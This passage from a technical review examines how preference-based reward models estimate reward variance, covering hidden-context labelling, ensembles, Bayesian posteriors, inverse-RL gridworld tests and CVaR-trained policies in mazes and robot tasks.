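Siththaranjan and colleagues made such a comparison with HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Human raters had judged some pairs of responses by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. A model trained on both kinds of label isn't given the rater's criterion, so the criterion is a hidden context that the experimenters know. At first, the criterion could still be inferred from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original rater, it agreed with the rater 63% of the time.

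| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models have their lowest $r^2$ on the mixed labels, as they should. The $r^2$ values mean little by themselves, since the categorical model's value on harmlessness labels alone is 0.53, the same as the other model's on the mixed labels. Part of the difference between the models may come from a term in the categorical model's training loss that rewards spread-out distributions.

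It's less clear that the fall measures disagreement between the two criteria, because plain label noise would also lower $r^2$. If two options have means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, $r^2$ is 0.5 and the better option wins 92% of the time. If someone reverses a random 20% of the labels, it wins 75% of the time. With the same means, the standard deviations must rise to about 2.1 to match that rate, which lowers $r^2$ to 0.19 even though nobody's preferences have changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random errors as hidden context, so the lower value is correct by their definition, but it would be a false alarm for a developer who wants to know whether two groups want different things.

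Training also differed, because the single-criterion models went through their data twice and the mixed model once to equalise the number of training steps. Training on each label twice may make a model fit the labels more confidently, which would also raise $r^2$. Training another model once on an equally large dataset with randomly reversed labels would have shown how much of the fall in $r^2$ was due to the conflict between criteria.

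Their test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, gives better evidence that the variance is high where it should be. The team collected 187 pairs of responses to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful response. The harmful response is often the more helpful one, so the two criteria conflict and the variance of that response should be high. They scored each response by its mean and then by its 1% quantile, the value that its utility has a 1% chance of falling below. For a Gaussian, this quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so switching from the mean to the quantile lowers the score more for a response with high variance.

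When responses were ranked by mean score, the mean-and-variance model preferred the harmful response in 30.5% of pairs and the categorical model in 32.1%. Ranking by the quantile lowered these figures to 20.3% and 13.4%, net changes of about 19 and 35 pairs. An ordinary model trained on the same labels preferred the harmful response in 25.1%. For the mean-and-variance model, a pair can switch to the safe response only if the harmful one has the larger standard deviation. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.4% and 66.2%, about two points below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The same calculation is missing for a distributional model trained on helpfulness labels alone. If that model's variance were also higher on harmful responses, the cause might be that such responses are unusual, rather than that the criteria conflict.

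### Four annotators and one variance

A developer who finds high variance may also want to know what each group prefers. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, tested this with four simulated annotators. Each annotator has a favourite point on a line and a tolerance for distance from it. If $f_i(x)$ is a bell curve centred on annotator $i$'s favourite point, the annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

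$$\frac{f_i(x)}{f_i(x) + f_i(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of $\log f_i(x)$. An annotator with a favourite point at 0 and a tolerance of 1 prefers 0 to 1 about 62% of the time and 0 to 3 about 99% of the time. For each comparison, the simulation picks an annotator at random and draws a label from that annotator's rule, so the data contain both hidden context and label noise.

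The ordinary reward model learned a blend of the four curves. The distributional model showed high uncertainty but didn't recover the separate peaks. The team's own method, variational preference learning, recovered all four curves. It works in three steps:

1. An encoder network reads several labelled comparisons from one annotator and outputs a distribution $q$ over a short code $c$, a list of numbers that stands for that annotator's tastes.
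2. The method draws a code from $q$ and gives it to the reward model together with the option, so the same option can have a different reward for each annotator.
3. The reward model predicts the annotator's label on another pair, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{label} \mid A, B, c)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c)\,\|\,p(c)\big).$$

The last term penalises codes that are far from a standard distribution $p$. The method receives no information about how many kinds of annotator there are or what distinguishes them.

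The comparison is uneven, though, because the encoder is told which labels came from the same person and the distributional model isn't. Poddar and colleagues describe this information as their method's only extra requirement, but the task is impossible without it. A distribution for each option can show that some people love it and others dislike it, but not whether the people who love one option also love another. The test therefore shows the value of grouping labels by person at least as much as the value of a better model.

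Their language-model experiments support this reading. In a dataset about pets, two simulated users both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about cats and dogs. On the pairs they disagree about, a small language model scored 63% as an ordinary reward model, 71% as a distributional model and 100% with the encoder. The encoder's examples were the same user's earlier choices between cats and dogs, which largely revealed the answer. A harder dataset includes only pairs on which two simulated users disagree, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty. Without knowing the user, a model can do little better than guess, and the ordinary and distributional models both scored about 50%. The encoder raised this to 75%. Accuracy is also the wrong score for a distributional model on such pairs, because it gives no credit for correctly predicting an even split.

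The encoder's benefit seems to come from identifying the user, based on two controls that Poddar and colleagues ran. When they reversed half of the example labels at test time, which removes all information about the user, the encoder's advantage disappeared. On data from a single user, their method scored 77.2% and the ordinary model 77.0%.

### Lasting disagreement or passing noise

With human labels, unlike in the simulations, nobody knows whether an annotator would give the same answer again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of chatbot responses. They found substantial disagreement on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. After reading samples of these pairs, they attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as the length or format of a response or an ambiguous request, and less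 to mistakes. Ordinary reward models still scored one response clearly higher on divisive pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label. The team's distributional models were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, improving AUROC by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen divisive pair above a randomly chosen agreed one.

That supports using distributional models to detect disagreement. It doesn't establish that the disagreement lasts, because the researchers inferred its causes from the texts. A difference in response length could explain why one annotator always prefers the shorter answer, or why another can't decide and answers differently each time.

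Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous labels leave open. For a given pair, let $\mu$ be the share of labels for the first option minus the share against. Each labeller has a lasting tendency between −1 and 1, and $\tau$ is the variance of that tendency across labellers. Finally, $\alpha$ is the share of responses that express no preference, which a forced choice turns into a coin toss. The labels determine $\mu$ and nothing else. Any values that satisfy

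$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

fit them equally well. With 60 of 100 labels for the short route, $\mu$ is 0.2, and $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.96:

| Labellers | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Same person gives two different answers | Two people give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the short route 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick short, 40% always pick long | 0.96 | 0 | 0% | 48% |
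| 20% always pick short, 80% have no preference | 0.16 | 0.8 | 40% | 48% |

Comparing more pairs doesn't help, because two populations with the same $\mu$ on every pair produce the same anonymous labels. A distributional model can fit a variance to those labels, but only its assumptions can distinguish between the two populations.

Asking the same person twice does help, because the last two columns of the table differ by exactly $\tau/2$ and a developer can estimate lasting disagreement by subtracting one rate from the other. Letting people decline to choose reveals $\alpha$. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed both results in a simulation with 512 anonymous labels for each pair and up to 64 repeated answers. A program had to decide whether each pair called for averaging out noise, personalising the response or asking for more information. It performed near chance with anonymous labels alone,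 and needed both repeated answers and the option to abstain to make all three decisions reliably.

The simulated data follow the constructions in the proofs, so the experiment checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about how people behave. The method also assumes that, given a person's lasting tendency, their second answer is independent of their first. If people remembered their first choice and repeated it, passing noise would look like lasting disagreement.

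## How is reward variance measured, and what shows that the measurement is right?

The term "reward variance" refers to two different quantities that methods compute for each option from the labels. Some methods measure how much the scores would change with other data or another training run. Others estimate how much an option's value varies from one judgement to the next.

### Disagreement among reward models

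The most common method trains $K$ reward models and takes the standard deviation of their scores for each option:

$$u(A) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(A)-\bar r(A)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar r(A)$ is the average score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten models gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman.

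Some of that spread may be harmless, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward. Suppose three models score a pair of responses 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 7 and 8. The gap is 1 for all three models, yet the scores for each response have a standard deviation of 3. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* avoid this with a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls all members towards the same level. Without such a step, it is safer to measure the spread of the gaps.

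The spread can also be too small. If each model is a table with one score per option, the loss has a single best solution and every member converges to it. With 60 of 100 labels favouring the short route, every member has a gap of 0.41 and the spread is zero, although the standard error is 0.20. Bootstrapping corrects this by training each member on a random resample of the labels, so that the gaps vary by about 0.20. Neural networks with different starting weights will disagree somewhat even without resampling, but that disagreement is not guaranteed to match the standard error. *RewardUQ* also adds a penalty for moving each member's weights away from their starting values, which helps preserve disagreement where there are no data.

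*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows how learned rewards can be wrong where data are scarce. Its grid has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The policy that collected the data rarely left that room, so the comparisons contain little information about the outside one. Single reward networks sometimes gave falsely high rewards there. Averaging five bootstrapped networks lowered these peaks across 20 random seeds. McKinney and colleagues used only the average, but mapping the spread of the five networks' rewards would have been a good test of whether an ensemble detects scarce data.

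The spread of an ensemble's scores is also hard to estimate from only a few members. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 46% with three members, 34% with five and 23% with ten.

### Variances that a network predicts

A single network can output a variance along with the mean. Lou and colleagues train theirs, called URM, on scores that annotators give each response for attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Scores avoid the problem of recovering a variance from pairwise choices. For an attribute score $R$, one version of URM minimises

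$$\log s + \frac{(R-m)^2}{2s^2},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The best $s^2$ is the average squared distance between the scores and $m$. If similar responses have scores of 2, 3 and 4, the best mean is 3 and the best variance is 0.67. This variance responds to disagreement between annotators, but also to errors in the predicted mean.

The other version draws a reward from the predicted distribution and minimises its squared distance from $R$. This loss pushes $s$ towards zero however noisy the scores are, as does the loss in Xu and colleagues' gridworld method. Yet this version picked the better response more often on a standard benchmark, so a reward model's accuracy is poor evidence that its variance is right.

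To separate label noise from lack of knowledge, Lou and colleagues train three URMs and measure lack of knowledge by the largest gap between their rewards. This works only if they calculate the gap from the predicted means. URM's design draws rewards at random, and if the gap were calculated from those draws, three identical models with a standard deviation of 1 would show an average largest gap of about 1.7, all of it from label noise. A smaller problem is that they measure label noise by adding up the attribute variances without weighting them. The reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, so an attribute that barely affects the reward can dominate its measured uncertainty.

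Repeated annotations separate label noise from uncertainty due to limited data more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures uncertainty due to limited data by the disagreement between networks, and label noise by the spread of several annotations of the same action. This requires several numerical ratings per item, which comparison datasets rarely have. *UBP2* (2026) uses an ensemble whose members each predict a distribution. It takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of the members' combined distribution and subtracts the average entropy of their individual distributions. The result is zero when all members predict the same distribution, even a wide one, and above zero when their distributions differ.

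### Overlap between reward distributions

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, derive a variance from ordinary comparisons. Their model, PURM, gives each response a normal distribution of rewards and predicts a preference by averaging the logistic function over random draws from these distributions. They argue that training shrinks the variance on pairs the model ranks correctly and increases it on pairs it ranks wrongly. For example, if the rejected response has a mean reward 2 higher than the preferred one, the loss is 2.13 when the rewards have no variance and 1.27 when their difference has a standard deviation of 3.

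The code printed in the paper's appendix computes a different loss. It averages the logarithm of the logistic function over the draws, whereas the formula takes the logarithm of the average. In the same example, the code's loss rises from 2.13 to about 2.6 as the standard deviation goes from 0 to 3. More variance raises this loss on every pair, whether or not the ranking is correct. If Sun and colleagues trained PURM with this code, training pushed every variance towards zero, and the remaining differences between variances depend on when training stopped.

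PURM's final measure of uncertainty is the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses. For a pair of responses with means $m_A$ and $m_B$ and standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, the overlap is

$$BC = \sqrt{\frac{2s_As_B}{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(m_A-m_B)^2}{4(s_A^2+s_B^2)}\right).$$

The overlap between two reward distributions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves it unchanged, which is useful because comparisons don't fix the unit of reward. But measuring uncertainty by overlap can reverse the order of the uncertainties. Suppose many responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The ordinary responses have an overlap of 1 with one another, but the last response has an overlap of only 0.44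 with each of them, so the most uncertain response is measured as the least uncertain.

Sun and colleagues tested the measure by reversing a growing share of the training labels. As expected of a measure of label noise, the average overlap peaked when about half were reversed and fell again as the reversed labels became the majority. But with half the labels reversed, training doesn't push the means apart, and closer means increase the overlap even if the standard deviations don't change. With every standard deviation fixed at 1, two responses have an overlap of 0.14 if their means are 4 apart and 1 if their means are equal. An ordinary reward model could therefore pass the same test with an arbitrary standard deviation of 1 assigned to every response. Closer means could also explain the higher overlap they found on unfamiliar kinds of text. Plotting the predicted standard deviations alone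 would have been more informative in both tests.

### A posterior over the parameters

Bayesian methods start from a prior over the reward model's parameters and calculate which values remain plausible after the data, the posterior. Sampling from the posterior is slow, so several of the methods *RewardUQ* surveys use the Laplace approximation, often only for the network's last layer. It places a normal distribution around the best parameters, with a width set by how sharply the loss curves there. If $z_A$ is the list of features the network computes for option $A$ and the prior has a variance of 1 in every direction, then

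$$u(A)^2 = z_A^\top\Big(I+\sum_{(B,C)}p_{BC}(1-p_{BC})(z_B-z_C)(z_B-z_C)^\top\Big)^{-1}z_A,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the labelled comparisons, and $p_{BC}$ is the predicted preference probability for each.

If there is only one feature, the compared options differ by 1 on it and the labels are evenly split, this becomes $u = 1/\sqrt{1+n/4}$ after $n$ labels for an option whose feature is 1. The standard deviation is 1 with no labels, 0.5 with 12 and 0.2 with 96. It measures how scarce the labels are, and it shrinks towards zero as they accumulate, however noisy they are. With many features, comparisons reduce the uncertainty only along directions in which the compared options differ. The reward of an option with an unfamiliar feature therefore stays uncertain, as it should. But if the network gives a new option the same features as a familiar one, the posterior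 is equally narrow for both, even if people would judge them very differently.

### Does the variance have the right order and the right size?

The easiest check is whether a model ranks uncertainties in the right order. If the true standard deviation is 1 in one case and 3 in another, a model that predicts 0.01 and 0.02 still passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a practical version of this check by measuring a reward model's error on the half of the samples with the lowest predicted uncertainty. In its tests, ensembles, dropout (which switches off random parts of a network) and general-purpose interval methods usually did better than random selection, but not consistently across datasets.

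Variance estimates only need to rank predictions correctly when they are used to choose which predictions to discard. A cautious agent that subtracts twice the standard deviation from the reward also needs the estimates to be the right size. Testing their size requires a true value in the same units, so an experimenter should first rescale the learned rewards until the differences between them match the differences between the true rewards.

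Coverage is a convenient measure for a posterior over a fixed reward. A 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. For a normal distribution, this interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. If every standard deviation is half the right size, only 59% of the true rewards fall inside. Coverage can still be right by accident. For example, overall coverage is 90% if half the options have intervals so wide that they always contain the true reward and the other half have standard deviations 22% too small.

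When the true reward is unknown, an experimenter can check preference probabilities instead. *RewardUQ* checks both the predicted probability and its bounds. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, each with a margin of 0.3 either way. The gap between them is then 0.4 to 1.6, so the preference probability is between 0.60 and 0.83. An observed share of 0.7 falls within these bounds and gets no penalty, while a share of 0.55 gets a penalty of 0.05 because it is that far below the lower bound. With a margin of 5 on each reward, the bounds run from almost 0 to almost 1, which makes them useless even though no observed share is penalized.

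*RewardUQ* therefore adds a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap. Write $T$ and $F$ for the shares of all pairs that the model gets right and wrong, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ for the shares that are confidently right and confidently wrong. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

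The score's maximum is 1, but label noise lowers it. If the better response wins 60% of the time in every pair, a model that predicts every probability exactly is confidently wrong on 40% of the labels and scores 0.11. A model with bounds too wide to be confident about anything scores 0. So a low score can result from bad uncertainty estimates or from noisy labels alone.

Collecting more labels helps to separate variance caused by scarce data from variation in the option's value. Only the first should shrink, so a variance that includes both should follow $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For example, a variance of 0.29 with 100 labels and 0.26 with 400 gives $b = 4$ and $a = 0.25$, so 0.25 would remain however many labels were collected. A method meant to measure scarcity fails this test if $a$ is far from zero, and a method meant to measure variation in value fails if its variance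 keeps shrinking towards zero. Measuring the variance at three or more label counts would also show whether the formula fits.

### Predicting several labels at once

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband et al., 2021) set a precedent for these tests outside preference learning. The testbed generates classification data with a random neural network, so the experimenters know the process that a learner has to infer. It scores the learner's predictions of single labels and its joint predictions of groups of labels.

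A joint score on ten labels can distinguish a model that treats uncertainty as noise from one that treats it as missing data, which a score on single labels can't do. For example, one labeller might choose the short route at random half the time, while another always gives the same answer but the data don't yet show which. The right prediction for the next label is 50% for both. But the chance that the next ten labels all favour the short route is 1 in 1,024 for the random labeller and 1 in 2 for the consistent one. A reward model's joint prediction is the probability of the whole set of labels, averaged over the parameter values that are still plausible.

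In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), most methods run on the testbed were statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned ordinary network when scored on single labels, but differed significantly when scored on joint predictions of ten labels. These results covered ten random seeds. *The Neural Testbed* also reports that several of the most popular Bayesian methods did badly on joint predictions. In a test where the learner had to choose which options to try, better joint scores were associated with better decisions, while better single-label scores were not. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found that an ensemble needed a fixed random function added to each member to perform well with little data. These functions keep the members' predictions different until the data make them agree, as does a penalty for moving away from the starting weights.

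A preference testbed could use the same score with little extra work, because a simulated labeller can produce ten more labels for a pair, or for several related pairs, as easily as one more.

### A gridworld with a known random reward

Some of the stronger standards already appear in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) uses a five-by-five grid with goals in the top-right and bottom-right corners. The reward at the top-right goal is random, with a mean and variance of 1, while the bottom-right goal is more reliable. A risk-averse agent supplies ten demonstrations, nine of which go to the bottom-right goal.

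Many methods look for a reward under which the expert does at least as well as the learner on average. Wu and colleagues instead look for a distribution of rewards under which the expert is at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total reward. They also train the learner to be cautious. In their published maps, the method recovers both goals and the high variance at the top right. A Bayesian baseline recovers the means reasonably well, apart from some false high values in the bottom-left corner, but misses the variance.

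This is a stricter test than the risky gridworld, which had no true reward variance to recover. But Wu and colleagues show the match for only one true variance and give no numerical error for it. The demonstrations would look the same if the expert cared only about average reward and the top-right goal had a lower average. The method assumes that the expert is risk-averse in order to attribute the avoidance of that goal to variance. Wu and colleagues accept that demonstrations alone don't identify a unique reward.

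The prior may also have helped the method estimate the correct variance. In the robot experiments, the prior is a standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1. If the grid experiment used the same prior, the estimate for the top-right goal could have been correct because only one demonstration went there, leaving the estimate close to the prior. Repeating the test with true variances of 0.25 and 4 would show whether the estimate changes with the true variance.

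The baseline's failure counts against it less than it seems to. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an expert who maximises expected reward reveals only the expected reward, even if the true reward is random. The variance in a Bayesian method of this kind measures the remaining uncertainty about that expectation, so it should shrink with enough demonstrations and should not match the reward's own randomness.

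### A gridworld with a reference posterior

Bajgar and colleagues check that kind of uncertainty against samples from the true posterior. They generated 100 random eight-by-eight grids, drawing each cell's reward from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. An expert gave five demonstrations of five steps on each grid. The team then compared their fast approximation, QVIRL, and an earlier one, AVRIL, with 5,000 posterior samples drawn using ValueWalk, a slow method.

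| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference posterior over rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Distance from the reference's predicted actions | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The distance in the top row is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Two normal distributions with the same width and means 0.5 apart have a distance of 0.5.

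QVIRL passes the coverage test, but a method that ignored the demonstrations would pass too. The true rewards are drawn from the prior, so the prior's 90% interval contains 90% of them. That interval is also not much wider than a good posterior's. The reference posterior gives the true rewards an average log-density of −2.43, which a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.75 would also give. The distance in the top row is a better test, because the reference posterior differs from the prior wherever the demonstrations are informative.

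AVRIL's predicted actions are nearly as close to the reference as QVIRL's, but its reward distribution is more than three times as far from the reference as QVIRL's. On a smaller, nine-cell grid, AVRIL's reward standard deviation was below 0.2 in five cells where the reference value was 40 to 64. Raising one tuning constant from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight cells, while lowering the constant to 0.1 essentially returned the prior. A developer without a reference posterior would have little basis for choosing among these settings.

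Errors can remain in the tail of the distribution even when coverage is good. Bajgar and colleagues trained cautious policies to maximise CVaR, the average return over the worst 10% of cases. On the reference posterior, the policy based on ValueWalk scored 62 and the one based on QVIRL scored 50 (higher is better). Coverage tests check each cell's 90% interval separately, but a policy's return depends on how the errors in many cells combine.

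In another example, the learner knows almost every reward on a small grid except that of one tile, for which the prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. A single demonstration is consistent with either crossing the tile or avoiding it. With the average reward under QVIRL's posterior, crossing is worth 8.0 and going around is worth 5.2, so the agent crosses. Subtracting two standard deviations reduces the value of crossing to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

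The change of route shows that the variance is large enough to affect the agent's choice, but it is weak evidence that the variance is the right size. If the standard deviation were half as large, subtracting two standard deviations would leave crossing worth about 5.3, and the agent would probably cross. But the agent would still go around if the standard deviation were twice as large. Bajgar and colleagues have better evidence that the size is right, because the posterior for the tile closely matches ValueWalk's samples.

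### Separating noise from scarcity

A preference testbed can vary noise and the number of labels independently. In a small illustrative design, which nobody has published as an experiment, an agent can cross four patches of ground, each with an average value of 0 to the labeller. The value of a crossing has a standard deviation of 1 on the two quiet patches and 3 on the two noisy ones. The experimenter collects 2,000 labels per comparison for one quiet patch and one noisy patch, and 20 per comparison for the other two.

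The labeller compares every patch with two reference routes, whose values average −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A quiet patch beats the low reference 92% of the time and the high one 8% of the time. A noisy patch beats them 74% and 26% of the time, because its value varies more. The patches differ in noise but have the same average value, a combination that a single preference probability for risky ground can't produce.

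If the learner knows the values of the two references, the correct answers are:

| Patch | Labels per comparison | Standard deviation of its value | Standard error of its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, ample data | 2,000 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Noisy, ample data | 2,000 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Quiet, scarce data | 20 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Noisy, scarce data | 20 | 3 | 0.67 |

An ordinary reward model should give all four patches about the same reward, and it outputs no variance. A Gaussian reward model should match the third column. A bootstrapped ensemble or a posterior over the average should match the last column, and so should the Beta-count method once its counts are converted to the reward scale. Noisy labels carry less information about the average, so noise also raises the values in the last column, but only by a factor of 1.6. Having a hundredth as many labels raises them by a factor of ten.

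The risky gridworld is like comparing only the top and bottom rows. Both kinds of variance rise between those rows, so a model would pass whether it measured either kind or a mix of the two. Comparing the noisy patch that has ample data with the quiet patch that has scarce data separates them. The variance should be higher in the noisy patch if the model measures the labeller's noise, and higher in the quiet patch if it measures the scarcity of data.

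Further controls would rule out other explanations. Swapping which patches are noisy would show whether the variance depends on the noise or on something about the location. A fifth patch with no labels should have the largest scarcity uncertainty. The experimenter could also replace the labeller's random values with weighted coin tosses that keep each pair's preference probability the same. Since the two sets of labels would be indistinguishable, a consistent shift in the variance would point to a fault in the experiment.

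One run isn't enough, even with the correct model. With 20 labels per comparison, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 0.4 on the quiet patch and 1.1 on the noisy one, and the difference to be detected between them is only 2. Twenty repetitions would reduce the error in that difference from about 1.2 to 0.3. Each repetition needs new labels as well as new starting weights, because retraining on one fixed dataset would repeat the same sampling error.

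## Does avoiding the risky region show that the reward model learned uncertainty?

Xu and colleagues print the learned rewards only for the gridworld. They test the mazes and robots indirectly, by training a policy on the learned reward and running it for 100 episodes. They record the true reward the policy earns and its violations, which are the time steps it spends inside the risky region. If the policy stays out of that region, they infer that the reward model captured the uncertainty there.

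Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani (2021), in *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, designed this test to check whether their policy-training method, CODAC, produces cautious behaviour. Their agent learned from the true rewards, which included a rare but large penalty inside the region, so the test involved no reward model. An agent can therefore pass it without any uncertainty about the reward function.

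### Training for the worst cases

Both teams train cautious policies with conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a robot runs ten episodes on each of two routes. The short route returns 60 nine times and −60 once, while the long route returns 40 every time. The short route has the higher average return, 48 versus 40. CVaR at the 10% level is the average return over the worst tenth of episodes, which is one episode here. It is −60 for the short route and 40 for the long route. At the 20% level, the short route's CVaR is the average of its worst two episodes, which is 0.

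In general, if $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the return that a share $u$ of episodes falls below, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du.$$

For the short route, CVaR is $60 - 12/\alpha$ whenever $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, so the long route has the higher CVaR at any $\alpha$ below 0.6. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

To maximise CVaR, an agent has to predict the spread of its future returns. CODAC uses a distributional critic, a network that estimates many quantiles of the return (32 in Xu and colleagues' version) where an ordinary critic estimates only the average. The critic learns from recorded steps. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it moves its quantiles for $s$ towards

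$$\hat r + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

where $\hat r$ is a reward drawn from the reward model, $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, and $Z(s',a')$ is the predicted return from the next state and action.

Randomness in the return can come from the reward or from the next state. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 60 or a state worth 20. Another action always leads to a state worth 40, but the reward model draws a reward of +20 or −20 with equal probability. Ignoring the discount, the critic learns the same even split between 60 and 20 for both actions. Ma and colleagues point out that a return distribution mixes randomness in rewards, transitions and the policy itself. A policy that avoids low quantiles therefore responds to all three sources combined.

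Xu and colleagues turn the quantiles into a policy with a moving threshold $q$, which starts at the return that 10% of episodes fall below. At each step the agent picks the action with the smallest average shortfall below $q$. After it receives a reward $r$, the threshold becomes $(q-r)/\gamma$, so a CVaR agent's caution varies with the rewards it has received. If $q$ is 20, a sure return of 18 has a shortfall of 2 and an even gamble between 60 and 10 has an average shortfall of 5, so the agent takes the sure return. If it had just received a reward of $-15$, the threshold would be about 35 and the shortfalls would be about 17 and 13, so it would gamble.

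### The mazes

The three PointMaze layouts copy the gridworlds, and an episode lasts up to 600 steps. Inside the risky region, each transition receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Xu and colleagues collected 30 runs from a policy that crosses the region and 30 from one that goes around it. They drew the 2,000 labelled pairs from these runs, with the usual 0.6 preference for the risky side.

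The experiment compared UA-PbRL with four other methods. One uses an ordinary reward model. Two use an ensemble of five reward models, one trained for average return and the other for CVaR. The fourth, contrastive preference learning, trains a policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. The table gives mean violations per episode, with the standard deviation over four random seeds.

| Method | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
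|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive preference learning | 310.5 ± 32.4 | 172.3 ± 12.5 | 83.6 ± 123.6 |
| Ordinary reward model | 272.7 ± 20.2 | 121.2 ± 5.9 | 71.1 ± 71.7 |
| Ensemble, average return | 265.8 ± 12.2 | 125.9 ± 15.3 | 107.1 ± 71.2 |
| Ensemble, CVaR | 172.3 ± 19.7 | 98.0 ± 16.1 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |
| UA-PbRL | 86.1 ± 86.4 | 5.2 ± 7.3 | 27.7 ± 33.1 |

UA-PbRL has the fewest violations in every maze, and the highest reward over the worst 10% of episodes. In Setting 2 the difference is almost certainly real. In Setting 1, the standard deviation is as large as the mean. Two seeds with no violations and two with 172 would produce almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation. That would mean half the runs avoided the region and half did no better than the cautious ensemble. A t-test on the reported figures gives a p-value of about 0.14 against that ensemble and 0.02 against the ordinary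 reward model. In Setting 3 the differences could easily be due to chance.

Some of this spread may come from the training objective. Ma and colleagues found that training directly for CVaR could be unstable, and suggested that estimates of the worst cases vary more than estimates of the average. On one of their walking tasks, the cautious version had worse CVaR than the version trained for average return.

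Caution had a mixed effect on average reward. In Setting 1, UA-PbRL averaged 32.6 ± 33.5, while contrastive preference learning averaged 47.6 with more than three times the violations. In the other two mazes, UA-PbRL's average was either the highest or within half a point of the highest.

Violations also depend on how well an agent navigates. In Setting 1, the ordinary reward model and both ensembles scored exactly −60 over their worst episodes on all four seeds, which is probably the score for using up all 600 steps without reaching the goal. An agent that gets lost can collect hundreds of violations without having chosen a risk if it is inside the risky region, or none if it is outside. Reporting how often each agent reached the goal, and how many steps it took, would separate poor navigation from risk-taking.

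### The robots and the ablations

The Ant and Swimmer tasks have the same movement noise as the mazes. On these tasks, Xu and colleagues also ran ablations, versions of the method with one part changed. One replaces the learned Beta prior with a uniform one. Another keeps the learned reward distribution but trains the policy to maximize average return. A third, D-PbRL, combines an ordinary reward model with CODAC's distributional critic.

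| Method | Ant, mean reward | Ant, worst 10% | Ant, violations | Swimmer, mean reward | Swimmer, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 21.8 ± 3.9 | −2,913 | 113.6 ± 11.5 |
| Uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44.4 ± 7.9 | −2,711 | 252.4 ± 19.8 |
| Average-return policy | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53.2 ± 6.6 | −2,575 | 230.8 ± 29.7 |
| Ensemble, CVaR | −1,677 | −2,592 | 51.2 ± 5.6 | −2,791 | 220.1 ± 28.6 |
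| Ordinary reward model | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58.4 ± 4.9 | −2,822 | 332.9 ± 22.6 |
| D-PbRL | −1,583 | −2,922 | 68.5 ± 6.5 | −2,698 | 316.7 ± 31.9 |

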